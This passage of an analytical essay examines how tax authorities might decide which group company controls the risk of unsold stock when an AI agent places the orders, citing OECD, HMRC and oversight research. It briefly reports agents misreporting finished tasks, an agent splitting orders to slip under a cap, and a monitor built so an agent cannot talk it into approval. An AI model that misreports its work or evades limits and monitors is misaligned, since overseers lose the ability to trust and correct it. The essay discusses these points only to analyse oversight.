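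Paragraph 7.72 of the draft therefore lists other evidence. According to EY, this includes minutes, emails, internal approvals, reports, memos and IT tickets (logged requests to technical staff). A company can also explain what benefit it expected and, if the benefit did not arrive within a reasonable time, why not and what it decided to do about it. The OECD prefers evidence recorded at the time of the events.

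The OECD draft represents the views of the delegates who prepared it, and PwC's *Beyond cost-plus* (2026) warns readers not to rely on it as an agreed position. Comments closed on 22 July, and the OECD planned a public meeting for November before finalising the text by 2027. Under the draft, the list is not a mandatory checklist, and the amount of evidence should be in proportion to the importance of the service.

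Companies and their advisers doubt that it will work that way. Financier Worldwide's *OECD transfer pricing chapter seven rewrite* (2026), by Shell's Marco Orlandi, warns that examples in OECD guidance often become things auditors expect to see. Practitioners quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Transfer Pricing Update Stirs Concern About Data Demands* (2026) fear more records will lead to more questions. KPMG's *Comments on Revisions to Chapter VII of the OECD Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (2026) accepts that an auditor may sometimes need IT tickets, but objects to making companies collect them routinely. It argues that whether a service exists is a question of fact and should not depend on any particular document.

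These critics have an interest in lighter requirements, but KPMG's argument is sound, and it also applies to control. A manager who thinks hard about every large order but writes nothing down has still made decisions. Without records, those decisions are hard to prove, and a company that wants to keep the profit from a risk would be unwise to rely on a tax authority taking her word for them.

The same types of record could help to show who controls PrincipalCo's risks, although the draft does not propose this use. Suppose an October ticket shows that the manager asked ServiceCo to cut the agent's air-fryer forecast by a quarter because of last year's promotion, and that ServiceCo did so that afternoon. The ticket shows that ServiceCo provided a service and that the manager made a decision about the risk of unsold stock. A second ticket might show that ServiceCo doubled the agent's spending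 limit and told the manager a week later. This ticket also proves that ServiceCo did some work, but it is evidence that she did not control the risk, so the number of tickets would not show who was in control.

The draft's request for an explanation when a benefit fails to arrive is also useful, because an approval log contains almost nothing about how the manager responded when things went badly. A March memo in which the manager compares discounting unsold toasters with holding them until Christmas would fill part of that gap.

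### Records that the agent writes

The agent could write all of these records itself. It could draft the memo about the toasters, email ServiceCo on the manager's behalf and enter a reason for her approving an order, such as "Stock and recent sales reviewed, quantity appropriate". If she then clicks to accept both the order and the reason, PrincipalCo has a detailed, correctly dated record, but it is no better evidence of a decision than her click.

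A date has traditionally made a document more convincing because writing false reasons every day for years was tedious. An agent can write a different plausible reason for each of 75,000 orders at almost no cost. If tax authorities start to expect more records, companies will probably use AI to produce them, often just to save time.

Anthropic had a related problem with its automated check, because an agent might talk the check into approving something dangerous. The check therefore sees the user's messages and the actions the agent attempts, but not the agent's explanations of them. It performed worse on real cases of overreach when the developers also gave it the agent's messages and the results of its actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) applies a similar principle to agents in general, calling an agent's success verifiable only if evidence outside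 the model's own account can confirm it.

For PrincipalCo, that means separating what the agent wrote from what other software recorded. The time the manager opened the sales figures, the quantity before and after she changed it, and the manufacturer's confirmation are useful if the agent cannot edit them. The agent's proposal is useful as a record of what it proposed, but its statement that the manager considered the proposal carefully is not useful.

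AI can also produce good evidence of what people did. An automatic transcript of a call in which the manager argues with ServiceCo about toasters may be more accurate than minutes an employee wrote afterwards with the tax authority in mind. Transcripts contain errors, so PrincipalCo should keep the recording too. It should also label the documents an agent drafted and keep the manager's edits to them. If she deleted the agent's reason for buying 4,000 air fryers and wrote that two of the shops were closing, a tax authority could check whether the shops had closed.

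## When limits set in advance amount to control

PrincipalCo's manager cannot properly check 300 orders a day. The company could instead set limits for the agent in September and let it buy anything within them until January. The manager would then no longer decide on individual orders, and any control she had over the risk of unsold stock would come from the limits.

### General policy and specific decisions

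The OECD's starting point is unfavourable to her. Paragraph 1.66 rejects "the setting of the policy environment relevant for the risk" as proof of control, along with minutes and signatures. In paragraph 1.76's example, one group company supplies stock to another, and people elsewhere in the group set a policy on how much money the group may tie up in stock, or on the minimum stock for each market. In the OECD's view, those people have not made a decision about the stock risk in that particular supply arrangement. The company that decides how many units to produce may control that risk.

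HMRC notes that some commentators read paragraph 1.76 to mean that managers who work within a board's limits are closer to mitigating risk than controlling it. HMRC sees no bias in the Guidelines towards any level of management, and distinguishes three cases:

- If the limits are wide, the managers who work within them may still make the decisions that control the risk.
- If the limits are narrow, setting them may be the decision.
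- If reports and approvals pass back and forth and the policy changes in response, the board may really control the risk or may only be rubber-stamping.

HMRC does not specify how narrow a limit must be, but an OECD example in paragraph 1.70 suggests that it can be quite broad. An investor hires a fund manager to choose investments from day to day. The investor decides how much risk to accept, whether to hire or dismiss the manager, what authority and objectives the manager has, and how much money to hand over. The manager generally has to report back regularly. On these facts, the investor controls the risk of loss without choosing the individual investments.

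The investor's decision about how much risk to accept looks much like the board's policy in paragraph 1.76, and the OECD does not explain why one counts as control and the other doesn't. A plausible explanation is that they leave different choices open. If the manager must spread the money equally over 100 companies, the failure of any one costs the investor 1 per cent of the investment, so the investor's own decisions determine much of the outcome. In the stock example, the policy does not set the number of units, which largely determines how many could go unsold.

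### Order caps, supplier lists and margin floors

HMRC wrote its three cases about boards and managers, so applying them to an agent is a further step. Suppose PrincipalCo is choosing between two sets of limits on buying air fryers for Christmas:

| Limit | Wide version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | No single order above 200,000 euros | 9,500 to 10,500 air fryers for the whole season, at 40 euros each |
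| Supplier list | Any manufacturer that passes a credit check | Two named manufacturers, with a deposit of at most 20,000 euros at each |
| Margin floor | An expected margin of at least 10 per cent | The same margin, at prices the shops have already agreed |

With the wide limits, the manager has decided almost nothing about the risk, because the agent could order 5,000 air fryers today and another 5,000 tomorrow. By December it could have spent 4 million euros on them, and PrincipalCo would lose 2 million if they sold for half their cost.

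With the narrow limits, the manager has committed PrincipalCo to at least 9,500 air fryers. These cost 380,000 euros, so the company would lose 190,000 euros if they all sold for half their cost. The agent can buy at most 1,000 more, which would add 20,000 euros to that loss. It still chooses the delivery dates and divides the orders between the two manufacturers, but she has made the main decision.

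This comparison gives a rough measure of how narrow a set of limits is, although neither the OECD nor HMRC uses such a measure. For each risk, PrincipalCo can calculate how much the agent could change the loss without breaking a limit. The same limits may be narrow for one risk and wide for another. The short supplier list determines most of the risk of supplier failure, because PrincipalCo can lose no more than 40,000 euros in deposits, but it does not limit the risk of unsold stock.

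Some limits are also weaker than they appear. A cap on each order does not restrict the total, since the agent can place several orders. Whether an order meets a minimum expected margin depends on the agent's forecast. If the agent expects shops to pay 50 euros for an air fryer that costs 40, the expected margin is 20 per cent, even if the shops turn out not to want it.

PrincipalCo could copy the fund manager and spread its money over many products. If the agent typically misjudges each of 100 equally large products by 20 per cent, and the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total will typically be wrong by about 20/√100, or 2 per cent. But the agent may use the same faulty forecasting method for every product, which can make the total wrong by the full 20 per cent. PrincipalCo therefore also needs a limit on its total stock.

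In the third case, the agent proposes new limits for 12 product lines each Friday, and the manager spends ten minutes on each. This could be real control, since she sees the totals and has time to consider them. But if the agent asks to raise the maximum from 10,500 air fryers to 14,000 and she agrees to that and every later request, she has no more control than if she approved orders without reading them. PrincipalCo could test whether she rejects bad limits by occasionally including an unreasonable one among the 12. The same concern arises if ServiceCo's team writes the limits and she only accepts them.

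### Finding the decision among thousands of actions

Insurers faced this problem before companies sold AI agents. For tax purposes, HMRC looks for the part of an insurance business that decided to take on a risk at a particular price, and does not count formal approval of a decision already made elsewhere. International Tax Review's *Deloitte OECD interview series part two*, published in 2024, discusses where that decision happens when software accepts and prices a policy automatically. The location matters to an insurer with a branch abroad because the rules used in many countries attribute the profit to the place where people take the key risks.

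The article leaves the question open. In it, Manuel de los Santos, head of the OECD's transfer pricing unit, accepts that the rules for branches sometimes lead to different conclusions from the rules for separate companies. He thinks it may be time to reconsider them, though mainly because of remote work.

People in such a system decide whether to offer flood cover in a river town, what formula sets the price and how much cover the company will sell there in total, though nobody decides to insure a particular house. If these people understand floods and set the limits narrowly, the decision about flood risk is probably theirs.

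HMRC also accepts that some risks require more frequent decisions than others. In a large, low-risk construction project, one early decision may matter most, while an innovative product needs repeated decisions. PrincipalCo's risk of unsold Christmas stock depends heavily on a few choices in early autumn, so limits set in advance suit it. Its price risk continues all year, so a limit set in September may be out of date by March.

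Control also includes deciding how to respond when things go badly, and the manager can make some of those decisions in advance. For example, she might require the agent to cut the price by 15 per cent when stock exceeds ten weeks' sales. That rule covers slow sales but not a newspaper report that the air fryers catch fire, so the agent also needs conditions for referring a problem to her.

### Oversight before and after the agent acts

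Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious, philosophical case for governing agents in this way. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, they argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing the overall pattern afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. They do not discuss transfer pricing.

Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week most of the people it turns down are students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader might have approved every refusal, but she cares about supervising students and would object to the pattern. PrincipalCo has the same problem when each of its orders is 10% too large.

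Baum and colleagues propose that the person write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, inspect what it did and then revise the agenda. They call this anticipatory oversight. The agenda has four kinds of content:

- the purposes of the work, and which takes priority when they conflict;
- boundaries on what the agent may do;
- considerations to weigh when the rules do not settle a case;
- conditions for referring a decision to a person.

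PrincipalCo's limits are mostly boundaries. Baum and colleagues consider a closed list of rules inadequate because the same fact can favour an action in one case and count against it in another. For example, a low price is a reason to buy more toasters, unless the manufacturer has cut it because a better model is coming. The manager could therefore add a consideration, for example that she would rather run out of a product that dates quickly than be left with unsold stock.

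Inspection is meant to improve the agenda as well as catch mistakes. The research leader may discover how much she cares about student access only when she sees a week of refusals. She can then add that priority to the agenda and check whether the next week is different.

### Tracking and tracing

The proposal draws on a theory of meaningful human control that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in 2018. It has two conditions:

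- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons were different, it would behave differently.
- Tracing means that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

PrincipalCo could test for tracking. If the manager learns that several shops are closing and tells the agent she wants to hold less stock, its orders should fall. An agent that splits a 300,000 euro order in two to stay under the 200,000 euro cap obeys the cap but does not track her reason for it. Baum and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

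The two conditions do not identify which company is in control. An engineer at ServiceCo could satisfy tracing, and the agent could track the wishes of both companies because their shared owners want the same profit. Baum and colleagues discuss a related worry that some reasons apply to everyone and so cannot show whose reasons a system tracks. They answer that an agenda records the reasons attached to a particular person's role. A tax authority would still have to find out who wrote the agenda and whether that person understood the risk.

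Tracing can also be a weaker requirement than the OECD's test. Under that test, if PrincipalCo has no one who understands air fryers, having someone elsewhere who understands the agent does not make up for it.

### The argument from responsibility

Baum and colleagues also argue that a person who properly oversees an agent in this way is thereby doing what her responsibility requires. In outline:

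1. A person has a duty, because of her role, to guard against the harms that her activities may cause others.
2. The agenda sets out the reasons that her role makes binding on her, so overseeing the agent through the agenda is based on the same role.
3. When the activity is using an agent, guarding against those harms consists of writing the agenda, inspecting the agent's conduct and revising the agenda.
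4. Therefore, overseeing the agent in this way is fulfilling the duty, and her role requires nothing further.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. PrincipalCo's manager might also guard against harm by having a laboratory test the air fryers, which does not involve supervising the agent. Baum and colleagues reply to part of this objection by including the decision whether to use the agent at all and by accepting that its provider and other people have their own duties.

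Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is about duty, and it does not follow that the person controls the risk. The manager could write a careful agenda and inspect every week's orders while the agent disregards both. She would have fulfilled her duty, but tracking would have failed.

Baum and colleagues would still expect her to answer for a harm within her role, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. It requires her to give an explanation, which may be a good one, so it does not imply blame. They also leave open who should pay for the harm. A company that assumes a risk, by contrast, bears the loss however careful it was.

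### Four failures and an illusion

When something does go wrong, Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures. The examples here apply them to PrincipalCo:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The person leaves something important out of the agenda | The manager caps each order but not the total stock | The manager |
| Translation | The system cannot put the agenda into a form the agent can use | "Avoid products that will soon be out of date" becomes a ban on everything launched over a year ago | The provider |
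| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda | It buys from a manufacturer that is not on the list | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody checks the agent's conduct against the agenda | The manager never opens the stock report | The manager, or the provider if the report is unusable |

More than one party may be fully answerable for the same harm. If the manager set a poor limit and the agent then broke it, both owe an explanation. A tax authority, however, has only one sum of profit to divide, so it cannot allocate the whole profit to both PrincipalCo and ServiceCo.

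Agendas and inspection reports may create an illusion of control, since a company could produce them on schedule without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They reply that an agenda that gives reasons differs from a compliance checklist, that following the agent's conduct over time differs from keeping records, and that the person remains answerable whether or not she completes the formalities. They claim only that these features make it possible to identify the illusion.

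The first two features help less than they seem to, because an agent can also write convincing reasons and inspection notes. Conduct, which the OECD emphasizes, is a better check. If the manager's October inspection found too many air fryers, someone can compare November's limits and orders with those from before the inspection. If neither changed, she should be able to explain why.

Under both the tax rules and this philosophical account, a person can control delegated work without approving every step, but she is expected to review the results. The OECD requires a company that outsources risk mitigation to do something close to inspection and revision.

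HMRC and Baum and colleagues differ about wide limits. HMRC would look for a decision by whoever acts within them. Baum and colleagues think a person can leave an agent a lot of freedom and still be in control, provided that the agent responds to that person's reasons. That may be true in principle, but a cap that the agent cannot exceed protects PrincipalCo even when the agent misunderstands the manager. Baum and colleagues judge that current agents do not meet their requirements, and conclude that businesses should defer high-risk uses until agents do. They cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

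Their account also covers only one person supervising one or more agents, not an institution or several people sharing that role. Applying it to PrincipalCo and ServiceCo therefore goes beyond what they claim.

### From approving to interrupting

Programmers who use agents a lot seem to move away from approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with about 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.

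Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

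Like an approval rate, an interruption rate does not measure how many of the agent's mistakes people caught. Some interruptions have little to do with mistakes. Claude itself classified 500,000 interruptions, attributing 32 per cent to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17 per cent to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much.

The agent also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help people who aren't watching, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

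Interrupting works well in programming because people can test the code and often undo a change. But it can take PrincipalCo's agent only a second to commit the company to buying 4,000 air fryers. The manager could interrupt usefully only if PrincipalCo held large orders for a few hours before sending them or negotiated a right to cancel.

Anthropic recommends that regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, and warns against requiring people to approve every action. It sells such agents, so it benefits from lighter requirements, but the poor record of routine approvals supports its advice. For the OECD, control would also require the manager to decide whether to intervene. Leaving the week's orders alone would count as a decision only if she had looked at them and chosen to do so.

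### Autonomy that an agent earns

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, recommend gradually relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". People would still decide at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They cite Singapore's framework for agents, which names four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and boundaries the user has set.

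Showing that an agent is reliable can take a long time. If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen orders and finds no bad ones, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one order in 10,000 is bad, she must check 30,000. At 30 proper checks a day, that takes 1,000 working days, or four years, and the provider will probably have replaced the underlying model before then. Showing that fewer than one in 100 is bad takes only ten days. PrincipalCo could therefore relax approval fairly soon for small orders that it can cancel, where a few mistakes do little harm. But a record of small toaster orders would be poor evidence for letting the agent choose the Christmas stock.

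With earned autonomy, someone examines the evidence, decides to widen a particular limit and specifies what would make her narrow it again. If she understands the risk, widening the limit is a decision about that risk. This differs from the drift in which a manager gradually receives more orders than she can check.

For tax purposes, though, a reliable agent could weaken PrincipalCo's claim to control. Each time the company widens the agent's limits, it leaves more of the decision to the agent. The fund manager example suggests that the claim can survive if PrincipalCo's people keep deciding how much money to commit and reviewing the results. Bengio and colleagues observe that governance has not caught up with how companies grant and adjust autonomy.

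### Limits that nobody chose

Someone chose the limits discussed so far. Candelon and colleagues argue that companies often set policy by accident when they give a pricing system a goal. They cite a US Senate investigation, which found that the number of concert tickets Ticketmaster sold at dynamic prices in North America rose by more than 700 per cent between 2019 and 2022. In their account, the system did what its designers intended, but nobody had defined how far it should go.

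They would fully delegate a pricing decision only if it is quickly reversible, routine and covered by explicit rules, and if the company could repair any mistake without a public crisis. In buying, a repeat order for a few toasters would probably meet these conditions, but the season's main order of air fryers would not, because it is neither routine nor easy to reverse.

A limit can also settle a question that its author never considered. Suppose PrincipalCo's margin floor applies to selling as well as buying. When toasters stop selling, the agent cannot discount them below cost, so they stay in the warehouse. PrincipalCo has in effect chosen to wait, although nobody compared waiting with selling at a loss.

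The goal itself can decide how much risk the company takes. A standard formula covers stock that loses its value after a season. If *u* is the cost of being one unit short and *o* is the cost of having one left over, the best order is the quantity at which

probability that demand is no higher than the order = *u* / (*u* + *o*).

Suppose an air fryer costs 40 euros, shops pay 50 and leftovers sell for 20. Each missed sale loses 10 euros of profit and each leftover loses 20, so the probability of meeting all demand should be one third. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 3,000 and 5,000, the agent should order about 3,670.

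Suppose an engineer at ServiceCo adds a penalty of 30 euros for each air fryer that a shop wants but cannot get. The cost of being one short rises to 40 euros, the probability becomes two thirds, and the agent orders about 4,330, which is 18 per cent more than before, although no cap or supplier list has changed.

If the engineer chose the penalty based on his understanding of PrincipalCo's trade, ServiceCo may have made an important decision about the risk of unsold stock. If he copied the figure from another company's settings, nobody made a decision about PrincipalCo's risk. The manager could take over that decision without learning the formula. Under the original figures, one leftover air fryer is as bad as two missing ones, and the penalty reverses this. ServiceCo could ask her which is closer to the truth.

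## The AI agent as tool, contractor or decision-maker

When PrincipalCo's agent orders 4,330 air fryers, a tax authority has to find the company whose people decided to take the risk of that order. The agent is not a company and has no people. The OECD Guidelines contain no rule for this case, so the answer depends on whether the authority treats the agent as a tool, a contractor or a decision-maker.

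*Transfer Pricing in the AI Era*, by Stelloh and Madiba of the accountancy firm BDO in South Africa, describes three policies under discussion, none of which is yet an international rule. Countries could treat AI systems as capital assets and attribute the profit to whoever owns or licenses them. They could treat AI as an extension of the workforce and look for the company that controls, funds or supervises its output. Or they could create a new category, the "functional actor", for AI whose autonomous activity counts in its own right. The article is mainly about intangible assets such as algorithms and data, so applying these policies to the risk of unsold stock goes beyond its main subject.

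### A contractor that cannot sign a contract

The closest existing rule is the one for outsourcing. Under paragraph 1.65, a company can hire someone else to mitigate a risk from day to day and still control the risk, provided that it is able to do four things and does them. The OECD had human contractors in mind. The last column extends the rule to software:

| What the company must do | With a quality inspector | With PrincipalCo's agent |
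|---|---|---|
| Set the objectives | Specify which defects to look for | Decide what the agent should aim for, and how bad a missed sale is compared with a leftover |
| Decide to hire the provider | Choose the inspection firm | Choose the agent after trying it on last year's sales, and decide whether to accept a new underlying model |
| Assess whether the work meets the objectives | Read the reports and check some of the products | Compare the agent's orders with what the shops sold |
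| Change or end the arrangement where necessary | Renegotiate with the firm or replace it | Change the agent's settings, or switch it off and buy another way |

PrincipalCo could lose some of these powers without noticing. A company usually knows when a new inspector arrives, but a software provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight. If ServiceCo's team accepts the new model without telling the manager, PrincipalCo is relying on a contractor it never chose. The right to switch the agent off is also of little use in November if PrincipalCo's two employees would need three months to find another way to buy.

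An advantage of the contractor view is that the manager does not have to do the agent's work. The view resembles the policy of treating AI as an extension of the workforce, which Stelloh and Madiba consider more consistent with current rules but hard to define. In PrincipalCo's case, the difficulty is that PrincipalCo funds the agent, ServiceCo supervises it and the group's parent may have chosen it, so a search for the company that "controls, funds, or supervises" the agent could lead to three different companies.

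The main objection is that the agent does more than mitigate risk. A quality inspector makes a recall less likely but doesn't decide whether the company should sell the product. An agent that buys 4,000 air fryers decides to take on a risk, and one that later discounts them decides how to respond to it. Control consists of these two kinds of decision, and a company can't outsource them.

In the OECD's example, a fund manager chooses investments every day, but the OECD describes his work as risk mitigation because the investor decides how much to risk and on what terms. Whether a choice counts as taking on a risk therefore depends partly on how finely one divides the risk. Replacing the 50 toasters that shops sold last week carries out an earlier decision to stock toasters, whereas choosing the whole Christmas range is a new decision. HMRC would consider a delegated responsibility separately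 if it involves enough risk to be economically significant in its own right.

When a human contractor does more than mitigate a risk, a tax authority can conclude that the contractor's company controls the risk and allocate the profit to that company, but it can't allocate profit to an AI agent. An agent also bears no risk of its own. A fund manager who invests badly may lose a client, which the OECD treats as the manager's own risk, but when an agent buys badly, the companies behind it bear the whole loss.

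The standard could also loosen. Under paragraph 1.97, a company passes the control test if an independent company takes on a comparable risk and does comparable work to manage it. If independent wholesalers start letting agents choose their Christmas stock after one short meeting, a group company could argue that one short meeting is enough. HMRC tells its staff to look closely when a group outsources significant control over key assets, products or services, and to consider whether independent businesses do the same. As more businesses use buying agents, HMRC staff may increasingly find that independent businesses do.

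### A tool and the people behind it

The OECD has considered unattended machines before, in its rules for foreign branches. A branch is legally part of the company that owns it, so it can't sign a contract with its head office to allocate risk. The OECD's *Report on the Attribution of Profits to Permanent Establishments* (2008) instead allocates risk according to "significant people functions", which for risk are people's active decisions to accept or manage it. In one of the report's examples, a company manufactures goods at its head office and sells them through a branch abroad. The risk of excess stock is likely to belong to whichever of the two makes the active decisions about stock levels.

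A server can sometimes count as a branch even though nobody works there. An OECD advisory group concluded in 2001 and 2004 that such a branch was likely to have only the assets and risks directly associated with the hardware. In 2008 the OECD went further, reasoning that a branch with no people acting for the company there could have no assets or risks at all and would therefore earn little or no profit.

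On this view, PrincipalCo's agent is a more elaborate server. It can do all the buying without earning any profit of its own, and the tax authority has to look for the people whose decisions the agent carries out. One practical advantage is that a group can't move profit to a country with no tax just by renting computers there.

The analogy is imperfect, because PrincipalCo is a separate company with a contract and the OECD wrote these rules for branches. The technology has also changed since 2008, when an online shop mostly followed rules that people had written. An agent can order an appliance that nobody at PrincipalCo or ServiceCo has heard of. The server example shows where the profit does not belong, but it gives an authority little help in working out where it does belong if the people behind the software decided almost nothing.

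Treating the agent as a capital asset is also a tool view, but it can produce nearly the opposite result, because the profit goes to the owner or licensee. Stelloh and Madiba call this policy administratively straightforward, though it may undervalue the companies that train or refine the system. It would also reopen the gap that the 2015 reform tried to close, since a cash box can own an agent as easily as a machine. David Sites of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton does not think ownership settles the matter under current rules. "Legal ownership really won't get you there," he said in a July 2026 webcast, as reported by Shaw in *Proactive AI governance needed for international tax challenges, experts say*.

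### An actor in its own right

The best argument for the "functional actor" category is that it may describe the facts more accurately. If the agent forecast the demand, compared the manufacturers and chose the quantity, and the manager had 24 seconds to look at the result, it is hard to call the order her decision. A rule that recognised the agent's part would also give companies less reason to employ people only to click to approve its decisions.

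But an agent can't bear a loss or pay tax. Even if a tax authority accepted that the agent made the decision, it would still have to choose a company to tax. Stelloh and Madiba mention a "tailored lens" for attributing the agent's activity but do not describe it. The obvious candidates are the company that owns the agent, the company that supervises it and any company with a branch where the software runs. The new category would therefore not settle the old disagreements.

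A group might go further and argue that the existing text allows an AI agent to be the decision-maker. In paragraphs 1.65 and 1.66, the OECD requires decision-makers to have competence, experience and information, but does not say they must be human. PrincipalCo could dismiss both its employees and claim that it makes every decision through an agent that knows the appliance trade better than anyone at ServiceCo. If the argument succeeded, a shell company could keep the profit from a risk just by subscribing to software.

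Tax authorities would probably reject the argument that an AI agent's decisions count as control over risk. The OECD's work on branches ties decisions about risk to people, and even critics of the control test, such as Collier and Dykes, understand it as a search for human activity. But it will become harder to reject the argument on the ground that agents lack competence. The better reason to reject it is that the rules divide profit according to what each company's people do.

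According to Shaw, guidance from the OECD and the American tax authority does not directly address transactions between AI systems, such as PrincipalCo's agent negotiating a price with a sister company's selling agent. That makes it important to document who controls the AI's decisions. The Grant Thornton advisers agreed that direct guidance is missing but thought that existing rules apply. In the United States, for example, companies have to fit AI into the rules for software, under which remote access generally counts as a service. This classification affects how the United States taxes the payment for an agent, but it doesn't determine who controls the risk of unsold stock.

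Starkov and colleagues, economic consultants at NERA, particularly emphasize another risk, that an investment in AI may fail. If ServiceCo's managers decided to spend 500,000 euros developing the agent, they may control the risk that it never works, but they don't necessarily control the risk that it buys too many air fryers.

### PrincipalCo under two sets of facts

Under current rules, the result for PrincipalCo depends on what the people around the agent do. In the first version of the facts, the manager has ten years' experience of buying appliances and chose the agent after testing it. She sets the season's total for each product line and can change the agent's settings without asking ServiceCo. Each week she compares the stock with the shops' sales, and she decides when to cut prices, but she doesn't check every order.

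In the second version, she is an accountant who approves the orders in batches. ServiceCo's team chose the agent, and three former appliance buyers on that team set the quantities and decide what to do with unsold stock.

The contract is the same in both versions and assigns the stock risk to PrincipalCo. In the fourth of the OECD's six steps, the tax authority compares the contract with the facts. In the first version, PrincipalCo controls the risk and can afford the loss, so it keeps the risk. In the second, PrincipalCo fails the control test, so the authority applies the fifth step and allocates the risk to ServiceCo, provided that ServiceCo can afford the loss.

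The sixth step is to price the deal. Suppose PrincipalCo buys appliances for 40 million euros and sells them for 44 million in a good year. In a bad year, a tenth of the appliances sell for half their cost, and sales bring in 41.6 million. Good and bad years are equally likely. PrincipalCo's other costs are 0.4 million and ServiceCo's are 1.6 million, so the group earns 2 million in a good year and loses 0.4 million in a bad one.

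If PrincipalCo controls the risk, it pays ServiceCo's costs plus 5 per cent and keeps the rest. If ServiceCo controls it, ServiceCo takes the gains and losses, and PrincipalCo receives only its own costs plus 5 per cent for processing the orders and, at most, a risk-free return on the 10 million euros it has tied up in stock at any time. It is entitled to no higher return because the accountant never considered whether the stock was a good use of the money.

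No investment is completely free of risk, so the OECD suggests using the interest rate on a safe government bond to approximate a risk-free return. The bond should be in the same currency and last as long as the investment. If several governments issue bonds in that currency, the authority should use the one with the lowest return. At an assumed 2 per cent, PrincipalCo gets 200,000 euros.

| Profit in millions of euros | Good year | Bad year | Average |
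|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 2.00 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| **PrincipalCo controls the risk** | | | |
| PrincipalCo | 1.92 | −0.48 | 0.72 |
| ServiceCo | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **ServiceCo controls the risk** | | | |
| PrincipalCo | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| ServiceCo | 1.78 | −0.62 | 0.58 |

The change moves an average of half a million euros a year from one country to the other, although the appliances, customers and contract stay the same.

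The accountant could improve PrincipalCo's position without learning anything about air fryers. If she assessed whether ServiceCo's buying was a sound investment for the 10 million euros, decided what return PrincipalCo should demand and could withdraw the money, PrincipalCo would control the financial risk of supplying it. PrincipalCo could then expect a return that reflects this risk, perhaps 5 per cent, or 500,000 euros a year instead of 200,000. ServiceCo would still have the risk of unsold stock.

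### The dispute over paying for contributions to control

Many groups will fall between these two versions. Suppose the manager sets the totals, but ServiceCo's buyers advise her on each product and decide some of the price cuts. PrincipalCo still passes the test, so it keeps the risk. But ServiceCo has contributed to control, and the two countries may disagree about what it should earn.

Some commentators argue that a company that does not bear a risk should never share in the gains or losses from it. In their view, the fourth and fifth steps have already settled which company bears the risk, and dividing the profit would reopen the question. HMRC disagrees, relying on paragraph 1.105, where the OECD accepts that a company that contributes to control without assuming the risk may appropriately receive a share of "the potential upside and downside". HMRC regards a profit split as one way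 to pay for that contribution, though it accepts that an ordinary fee will be right in most cases.

An authority that splits the profit has to choose whether to split the profit the companies expected or the profit they made. Suppose ServiceCo's contribution entitles it to a quarter of what PrincipalCo has left after paying the fee, ignoring any return PrincipalCo should first earn on its money. A quarter of the expected profit is 180,000 euros every year. A quarter of the actual profit is 480,000 in a good year and a loss of 120,000 in a bad one. Both methods average 180,000 a year, but ServiceCo bears some of the risk only when the actual profit is split.

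HMRC would normally use expected profit if ServiceCo has not assumed any of the risk. It would consider actual profit if there were evidence, such as a comparable deal, that independent companies would have agreed to share it. HMRC's reading fits paragraph 1.105 better than its opponents' does, but it doesn't determine whether ServiceCo should get a quarter of the profit or a tenth. That proportion can matter far more than the fee, since raising ServiceCo's mark-up from 5 to 6 per cent would add only 16,000 euros a year. Mat Knudson of Grant Thornton also said the larger disputes about AI often involve a share of profits, not a service provider's mark-up.

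If profit is allocated according to people's decisions, ServiceCo would have to show what its buyers decided, because the agent's 75,000 orders a year would not count as ServiceCo's contribution to control. A team that only kept the software running would earn a service fee, however profitable the orders were.

### When nobody controls the risk

Now suppose that the accountant approves everything, that ServiceCo's engineers copied the agent's settings from a sister company that sells shoes, and that the parent approves PrincipalCo's yearly budget without discussing appliances. None of these people decided whether PrincipalCo should risk having thousands of unsold air fryers, and none could have judged that risk.

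In paragraph 1.99, the OECD allows for exceptional cases in which no group company both controls a risk and has the money to bear it. The tax authority must determine why this happened and what adjustments would produce an arm's length result. It may also need to consider whether the deal makes commercial sense. If it disregards the deal, a company that supplied only money could get even less than a risk-free return.

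The OECD gives no formula for these cases. A tax authority would probably look for an earlier human decision, because somebody must have connected the agent to the company's money and left it running. But an engineer who has never thought about the risk of unsold stock has made no decision about it, even if he started the agent.

The tax authority may still be tempted to find a person who controls the risk, because the profit has to be allocated to some company. HMRC sees no explicit minimum amount of control in the Guidelines, so a person who did very little could entitle her company to a large profit. A group could exploit this by basing the only employee who ever looks at the stock totals in a low-tax country.

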